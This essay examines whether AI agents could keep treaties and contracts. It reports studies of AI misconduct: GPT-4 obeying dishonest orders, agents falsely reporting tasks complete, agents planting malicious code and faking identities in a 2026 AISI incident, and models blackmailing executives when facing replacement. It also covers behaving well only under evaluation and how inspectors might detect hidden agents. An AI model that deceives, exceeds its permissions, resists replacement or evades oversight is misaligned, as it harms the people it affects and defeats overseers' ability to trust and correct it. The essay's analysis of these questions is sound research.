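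Poirier and Hoffman also report that provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency had no association with effectiveness. This finding is inconvenient for O'Keefe, whose scheme depends on inspection. But under many human rights treaties, oversight consists of a committee reading governments' reports about themselves, which is very different from examining the agents that will carry out a promise. The statistical method is another reason for caution. To compare different outcomes, the researchers converted them to Z-statistics, which divide an estimate by its standard error. These measure how clearly an effect stands out from noise, so a small effect in a big sample can produce a large Z-statistic. Drafters may also add enforcement where they expect compliance to be hard, or agree to it only where compliance will be easy, and either would distort the comparison between treaties with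 and without enforcement.

The review also found larger effects when studies measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force. This fits poorly with an explanation based on punishment, because fear of prosecution should grow once the law is in force. Hoffman and colleagues infer that successful treaties work more through socialisation and norms than through long-term legal processes.

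The best-known study of punishing individuals is Jo and Simmons's *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016). For 101 states that had experienced a civil war since 1945, they counted the civilians whom government forces intentionally killed each year from 1989 to 2011, and they did the same for 264 rebel groups. Their statistical model controlled for factors including the type of government, whether a civil war was under way and how many civilians rebels were killing.

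Jo and Simmons's model predicts that a government that had ratified the ICC's founding treaty would kill about 53 civilians where one that had not would kill 100 (a factor of 0.531). One additional ICC investigation a year, sustained over three years, was associated with 0.570 times as many deaths. Jo and Simmons also scored countries from 0 to 3 on whether their domestic law covered international crimes, and each additional point was associated with 0.61 times as many deaths. Of the study's results, this one comes closest to testing Article VII, because it concerns national criminal law. It fell just short of statistical significance once Jo and Simmons accounted for countries' wider preferences for peace and justice.

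Joining the court is voluntary, so governments that were already becoming less violent may have been more likely to join. Jo and Simmons compared similar countries to reduce this problem and found much the same pattern, but they accept that this method cannot account for differences that nobody measured.

Even if the court did reduce killing, fear of prison may not be the reason. Jo and Simmons distinguish "prosecutorial deterrence", which comes from the risk of trial, from "social deterrence", which comes from the informal costs of breaking the law. Both seem to matter. In countries that had ratified the court's treaty, each additional human rights organisation was associated with 3 to 6 fewer killings, while elsewhere extra organisations made almost no difference. Foreign aid showed a similar pattern, perhaps because governments feared losing it. Jo and Simmons say they are not trying to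 separate the two kinds of deterrence, which reinforce each other.

The results for rebels partly test whether fear of trial drives compliance. In 2017 Jo and Simmons published a correction after Michael Broache, a political scientist, found duplicate entries in the rebel data. The results for governments did not change, but ratification was now associated with more killing by rebels. The corrected coefficient of 0.534 corresponds to an increase of roughly 70 per cent. The court's investigations still seemed to restrain rebels, but the effect was only marginally significant. About half of the people the court had indicted were rebel leaders, so if fear of trial were the main influence, ratification should have restrained rebels as well. Rebels may know less about the court, or governments may respond largely to the loss of aid and legitimacy, which matter less to most rebel groups.

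Researchers still disagree about whether international criminal law deters violence. According to Dancy (2024), some think it deters at least some violence, others think it deters none, and a third group thinks it may make matters worse.

The study's evidence also concerns principals more than agents. International prosecutors have mostly pursued political and military leaders, who would be giving the orders to an AI. A president who sent AI agents to kill civilians could still face trial in The Hague, although he or she might find it easier to claim that the agents had acted on their own. The ICC evidence therefore somewhat supports the idea that personal liability restrains governments, but it gives little reason to think that this restraint would disappear if AI agents replaced soldiers and clerks.

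### Biopreparat and Budapest

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, and spent the following years building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people, but no senior insider revealed it to the West for about fifteen years.

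Fear of punishment did affect these people, but it worked against the treaty. Soviet prosecutors were not going to charge scientists for work the leadership had ordered, but revealing a state secret could count as treason. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that a security officer told new staff about the convention and assured them that the Americans were breaking it too. Many employees could therefore think of the work as patriotic.

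Replacing the programme's staff with AI would have removed the people who eventually disclosed it. It would not have weakened deterrence, because the staff did not fear breaking the treaty. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. The case is poor evidence for deterrence and better evidence for Maas and Olasunkanmi's point about whistleblowers, though one senior defector in fifteen years is a weak safeguard.

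O'Keefe's example of a broken promise is the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Lawyers dispute whether the memorandum is legally binding. It contains no penalties and, for most disputes, provides only for consultation. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

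President Vladimir Putin later said on Russian television that he had personally given the order to begin returning Crimea to Russia, so the breach was not the work of a disloyal or overzealous agent. Western governments began freezing the assets of Russian officials in March 2014, but this did not prevent the invasion in 2022. The ICC issued a warrant for Putin in 2023 for the unlawful deportation of children, a war crime, not for breaking the memorandum. The soldiers who crossed the border also had little reason to expect punishment for that breach, and enough of them obeyed orders for the invasion to go ahead.

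Lawless AI soldiers would have obeyed orders to breach the memorandum, just as human soldiers did, so the example does not show that the agreement depended on human soldiers' fear of punishment. It illustrates O'Keefe's broader worry about promises that one side must keep after the other has lost its means of retaliation. An army that refused those orders, as treaty-following AI is supposed to, would have changed the outcome, but Russia would first have had to agree to build one.

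### The 2026 understanding on military AI

After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that month that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

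Xi and President Joe Biden made an earlier, firmer promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced this in a statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The two governments have also been willing to put other military commitments in writing. In September 2026 their armed forces agreed to sign, as soon as possible, a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

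Without a text, the scope of the Shenzhen understanding is uncertain. In the same interview, Bessent spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and of AI not being autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would violate the broader version but perhaps not the narrower one. Chayes and Chayes would expect disputes over wording like this even between governments acting in good faith. An AI agent could not reliably follow the understanding, because nobody has settled what it forbids.

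No official has reason to fear prosecution for breaching the understanding, because it creates no crime and neither the United States nor China belongs to the ICC. Compliance would have to rest on reciprocity and reputation. Both depend on detecting breaches, and an outsider watching a missile launch cannot easily tell whether a person approved it.

If the two countries kept the promise, however, they would preserve some of what O'Keefe fears losing. A human who must approve an attack can refuse or tell a journalist, and a court can try that person for a war crime. How well this works depends largely on whether the officer has time to examine the decision or only confirms what the software recommends. Trump and Xi can discuss such details when they meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

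## Tests of whether AI agents refuse unlawful orders and whether inspectors could tell

Human subordinates sometimes refuse a dishonest order even when they would profit from obeying it, which helps protect treaties and contracts. If AI agents refused just as often, replacing people with AI would weaken this protection little. Researchers have directly compared humans and AI agents on this, though in games about money rather than in government offices.

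### Dishonest orders to people and to machines

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on delegating tasks that reward cheating. In the experiment closest to O'Keefe's premise, 390 people acting as principals wrote instructions for an agent that would report a series of die rolls, and higher reported numbers earned more money. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn a bonus for doing what the principal wanted. The researchers also gave the instructions to OpenAI's GPT-4.

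People and GPT-4 nearly always obeyed honest instructions. When the principal wanted as much cheating as possible, people complied 42 per cent of the time and GPT-4 93 per cent, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports. In a second game, players earned income and then declared it, knowing that 35 per cent of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. People complied with 26 per cent of fully dishonest instructions in that game, and GPT-4 with 61 per cent. Three other models from 2024 also complied far more often than people. The gap remained when the researchers gave people the instructions written for AI models and gave the models those written for people.

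The experiment supports the claim that AI agents are more obedient, but it provides little evidence about fear of punishment, because the payoffs did not penalise cheating and human agents who refused gave up a bonus. Köbis and colleagues attribute the refusals to the moral burden of cheating, which a machine does not bear. This fits Maas and Olasunkanmi's point about scruples, and they cite the study. An official who also feared prosecution might refuse even more often, but the experiment can't show how much more.

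Misreporting die rolls is also quite different from breaching a treaty. The stakes were a few cents a roll, and misreporting a roll is dishonest but not a crime. Officials work in hierarchies and may see a breach as patriotic, as many Biopreparat employees apparently did, so they might refuse less often than these participants.

The experiments on principals may matter more for O'Keefe's firm Y, whose agent maximises the value of Y's shares. When people reported their own die rolls, 95 per cent were honest, but only about 15 per cent chose honesty when they delegated the reporting by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The dial let them get the cheating they wanted without asking for it, and Y's managers could do the same with their agent. In a supplementary study, principals who chose agents by their past reports preferred dishonest ones, much as the employer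 in Shah's example replaces a chauffeur who will not speed.

Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the models from cheating. They wrote three reminders, ranging from a general statement about fairness to a ban on misreporting, and put each one either in the system's background instructions or at the end of the principal's message. The ban at the end of the principal's message worked best. This is mildly encouraging for treaties, which can contain specific prohibitions. But a principal who wants to breach a treaty will not add the prohibition voluntarily, so the other party would need some assurance that it had been added.

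### How agents behaved in 2026

Agents have become far more capable since those experiments. Much of the recent evidence is about agents that break rules without being told to while pursuing an acceptable goal.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a routine cybersecurity evaluation of agents with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Dunton reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) that agents had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and had created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code.

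In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, pursued the attack. The attack was unsanctioned, so the incident illustrates how an agent may break rules while doing a permitted task. It does not show whether the agent would have refused an unlawful order or complied with a treaty.

Questioning an agent about the law also would not show whether it would refuse unlawful orders, because it could correctly describe what a treaty forbids and still do it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a gap between knowing and doing, and warns that good scores on tests of moral judgement may not carry over to agents.

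*Agents of Chaos* (2026) is a closer test of improper orders. In it, people asked agents belonging to somebody else to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of these requests and disclosed 124 email records. They refused only what looked overtly suspicious, such as handing over their own configuration files. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes several cases in which agents reported a task as complete when it was not, so an inspector who relied on an agent's own reports could be misled.

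Models do much better when a request is plainly unlawful. Hernandez Delgado describes a 2025 experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 requests for help in violating the laws of war, for example by targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests. These were single, undisguised requests to a chatbot, not tasks for an agent. The results probably differ from the die-roll results because these requests sounded more alarming. Many breaches of a stabilizing agreement, such as leaving some income out of a profit-sharing calculation, would sound dull, more like misreporting a die roll than attacking civilians.

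### How a treaty-following agent would decide

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that an agent check its goals and plans against a treaty's text before acting. They sketch one way to do this with a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

Suppose a treaty caps the computing power that a state may use in a single training run, and an official tells an agent to split a large run between two ministries so that each part stays under the cap. The agent would notice the treaty issue, find the relevant provision, and consider what "a single training run" could plausibly mean. If the text did not settle this, it would consult other international law, or the rulings of any arbitral body that the treaty had set up, and rank the possible readings. It would then estimate how likely the plan was to breach the treaty. The treaty could specify how much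 legal risk was acceptable. If the plan exceeded that level, the agent would refuse and perhaps suggest a lawful alternative. Otherwise it would go ahead.

A full legal analysis before every action would take a lot of compute, so Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could rely on rough legal intuition in routine cases, as people do, or reuse stored reasoning from similar cases.

By default, the agent would interpret the text under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Article 31 requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter must also consider the parties' later agreements and practice and other relevant rules of international law. If the meaning is still unclear or the result is absurd, Article 32 lets the interpreter consult the negotiating records.

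A state could exploit these rules by flooding the internet with false accounts of how the parties had applied the treaty, hoping that agents would treat them as evidence of practice. Maas and Olasunkanmi point to a network of pro-Russian websites that published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence chatbots. They propose letting agents consult only an authenticated record.

Agents' partiality toward their own governments is harder to remove. Government lawyers often choose a defensible reading that suits their government, and Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that ignored national interests altogether. Two states' agents might then follow different readings of the same treaty. O'Keefe's sixth clause, under which the more restrictive reading prevails, would prevent much of this divergence, but it would also make the treaty more demanding and perhaps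 make states less willing to sign it.

States could instead write their own rules of interpretation, define technical terms in advance and appoint a tribunal whose rulings the agents must follow. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases. In the example, before any official tried dividing a training run, it could decide whether doing so evades the cap. Over time, though, its rulings might drift from what the parties intended, and some parties might withdraw.

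### Whose act it would be

If a treaty-following agent broke the treaty anyway, the other party would want to hold the state responsible. One obstacle is the International Law Commission's commentary, which says that a state cannot act by itself and that at least "some action or omission" must come from people. Maas and Olasunkanmi answer that this requirement is easy to meet, since people deploy the agent and instruct it.

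They then offer several ways to hold a state responsible for an agent's conduct under the Commission's articles, none of which requires making the agent a legal person. An agent that cannot run without the state's computers may be so dependent on the state that it counts as a state organ in fact. A state is also responsible for conduct that it instructs, directs or controls, and it can normally switch its agents off. It may also adopt an agent's conduct as its own afterwards. The safest course would be for the treaty to state that each party is responsible for every AI system deployed under its jurisdiction or control.

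Such a clause would affect the agent's reasoning as well as the remedies. Without it, a sophisticated agent might conclude that it could ignore the treaty because it was neither a signatory nor an organ of any state. O'Keefe's third clause closes the same gap for contracts. Maas and Olasunkanmi reject international legal personality for agents partly because it would separate them from the state whose promise they are supposed to keep.

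### Can AI reason well enough about law?

An agent can't follow a treaty that it misreads. In 2025, researchers anonymously submitted AI-written briefs to the Jessup competition, a leading contest in which law students argue a fictional international dispute. Maas and Olasunkanmi report that the briefs received average to superior scores, and that some scores were nearly perfect. Judges praised the briefs' organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker.

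AI models' grades in American law schools also improved quickly. O'Keefe and colleagues note in the proceedings of the Cambridge workshop that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. Models have advanced a great deal since, so lack of legal skill is unlikely to be the main obstacle for long. Some rules will stay difficult for any interpreter. For instance, the laws of war require an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage without a formula, which is much harder than applying a cap on computing power.

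Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that AI models described the correct legal method without using it, a problem that better grades would not necessarily fix. They asked the models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The models said the correct method was to look for evidence of what states do and believe, and they gave plausible answers. When Deeks and Hollis pressed them on how they had reached those answers, they learned that the models had instead run a general literature search, which included sources such as reports by non-profit organisations.

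This makes reading an agent's reasoning a less reliable way for a treaty partner to check whether the agent took the treaty seriously. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that nobody can read a human judge's mind either, and that people trust judges whose rulings are consistent and free of improper influence. The parties could test agents on many cases until they were satisfied with the conclusions, however the agents reached them. Maas and Olasunkanmi also give the counterargument that human judges probably share the concepts of the people who drafted the law, while nobody can assume that an AI does. Testing conclusions may still be good enough for a treaty, but only if agents behave the same way outside the tests.

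### What inspectors could establish

O'Keefe's second clause lets a neutral third party inspect each side's agents. The inspector would still need a legal text if it checked the agents directly for harmlessness, as one reader of the 2022 post suggested, since some harms exist only because of the agreement. For example, if Y's agent keeps money for Y's shareholders, it wrongs X only if X is entitled to a share. Checking for harmlessness would also be no easier, because the inspector would still have to predict how the agent would behave later.

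The same reader's more troubling objection was that decision-makers who need inspections to keep them honest have a reason to subvert the inspections, so what matters is having people in charge who would cooperate without them. Inspection cannot make a determined cheat trustworthy, but honest parties still need it to show that their agents will keep the agreement. It also makes cheating harder, since a state that wanted to use a henchman would have to hide it.

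Maas and Olasunkanmi list several ways to make it harder for a state to hide modified or unapproved agents. Inspectors could compare the model running in a data centre with an approved copy to detect changes. They could also check the centre's energy use for signs of computation missing from the agents' records. Approved agents might also have to connect regularly to a certified server, which would check samples of their legal judgements against those of an independent agent. A state could still run unapproved agents in a secret data centre or through a nominally private company. Large data centres are hard to conceal from satellites, spies and anyone watching the electricity grid, but a small operation might escape notice.

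Most of these measures establish which model a state is running, but not whether the approved model is really treaty-following. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully under evaluation and stops once oversight weakens. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

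Hernandez Delgado's critique relies mainly on a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic put 16 models in simulated companies and gave them harmless business goals. When the models faced replacement or a conflict with the company's new direction, every major model tested did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmailing an executive or leaking confidential plans. Explicit instructions not to do these things made the behaviour less common but did not eliminate it. Hernandez Delgado concludes that a legal standard is no easier to instil in AI than one based on human values. The scenarios were artificial and designed to create pressure, so they cannot show how often agents would misbehave in ordinary work, though a treaty partner would worry most about how agents behave under high pressure.

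Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that overseers may struggle to distinguish a treaty-following agent from a henchman that looks like one only while someone is watching, and they do not think current agents are reliable enough for their scheme. They disagree with Hernandez Delgado mostly about how soon research will solve the problem.

Governments have begun to run tests that resemble such an inspection. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models followed their intended goals and found no confirmed sabotage. A treaty inspector would probably report in similar terms, and the other party would have to decide how reassuring that report was.

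Passing every test gives limited assurance, even if an agent behaves identically in tests and in use. If an inspector runs 1,000 independent tests and finds no violation, the usual 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate is about three divided by the number of tests, or 0.3 per cent. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that an agent might make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. If 100,000 of them resembled the tests, up to about 300 violations a year would be consistent with that result. The bound would not hold if the agent behaved better in tests than in use.

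Hernandez Delgado therefore recommends against relying on a single certificate. Inspectors should test agents over long conversations, with real tools and under adversarial pressure, and repeat the tests after each significant update. They should also record how often an agent refuses lawful requests, because an agent that refused everything would pass any test of obedience to the law but be useless. After deployment, somebody would need to keep monitoring the agent, with the power to restrict it or shut it down. Developers could also train models on many examples of lawful AI, in the hope that lawfulness becomes part of how a model represents itself, though Hernandez Delgado acknowledges the idea has had little testing.

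Continued monitoring would be intrusive, and states have often rejected arms control agreements because inspection would reveal too much. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that treaty-following agents would reduce the need for monitoring. How much is needed depends on what the treaty requires. If one state must transfer money or technology on a fixed schedule, the recipient will soon notice a missed delivery, whatever kind of agent was responsible. But if a treaty bans a government from using AI to automate AI research inside its own network, outsiders might not learn of a breach for a long time. They would have to rely much more on inspecting the agents, and an agent that behaved well only under observation would have the most opportunity to break this kind of treaty.
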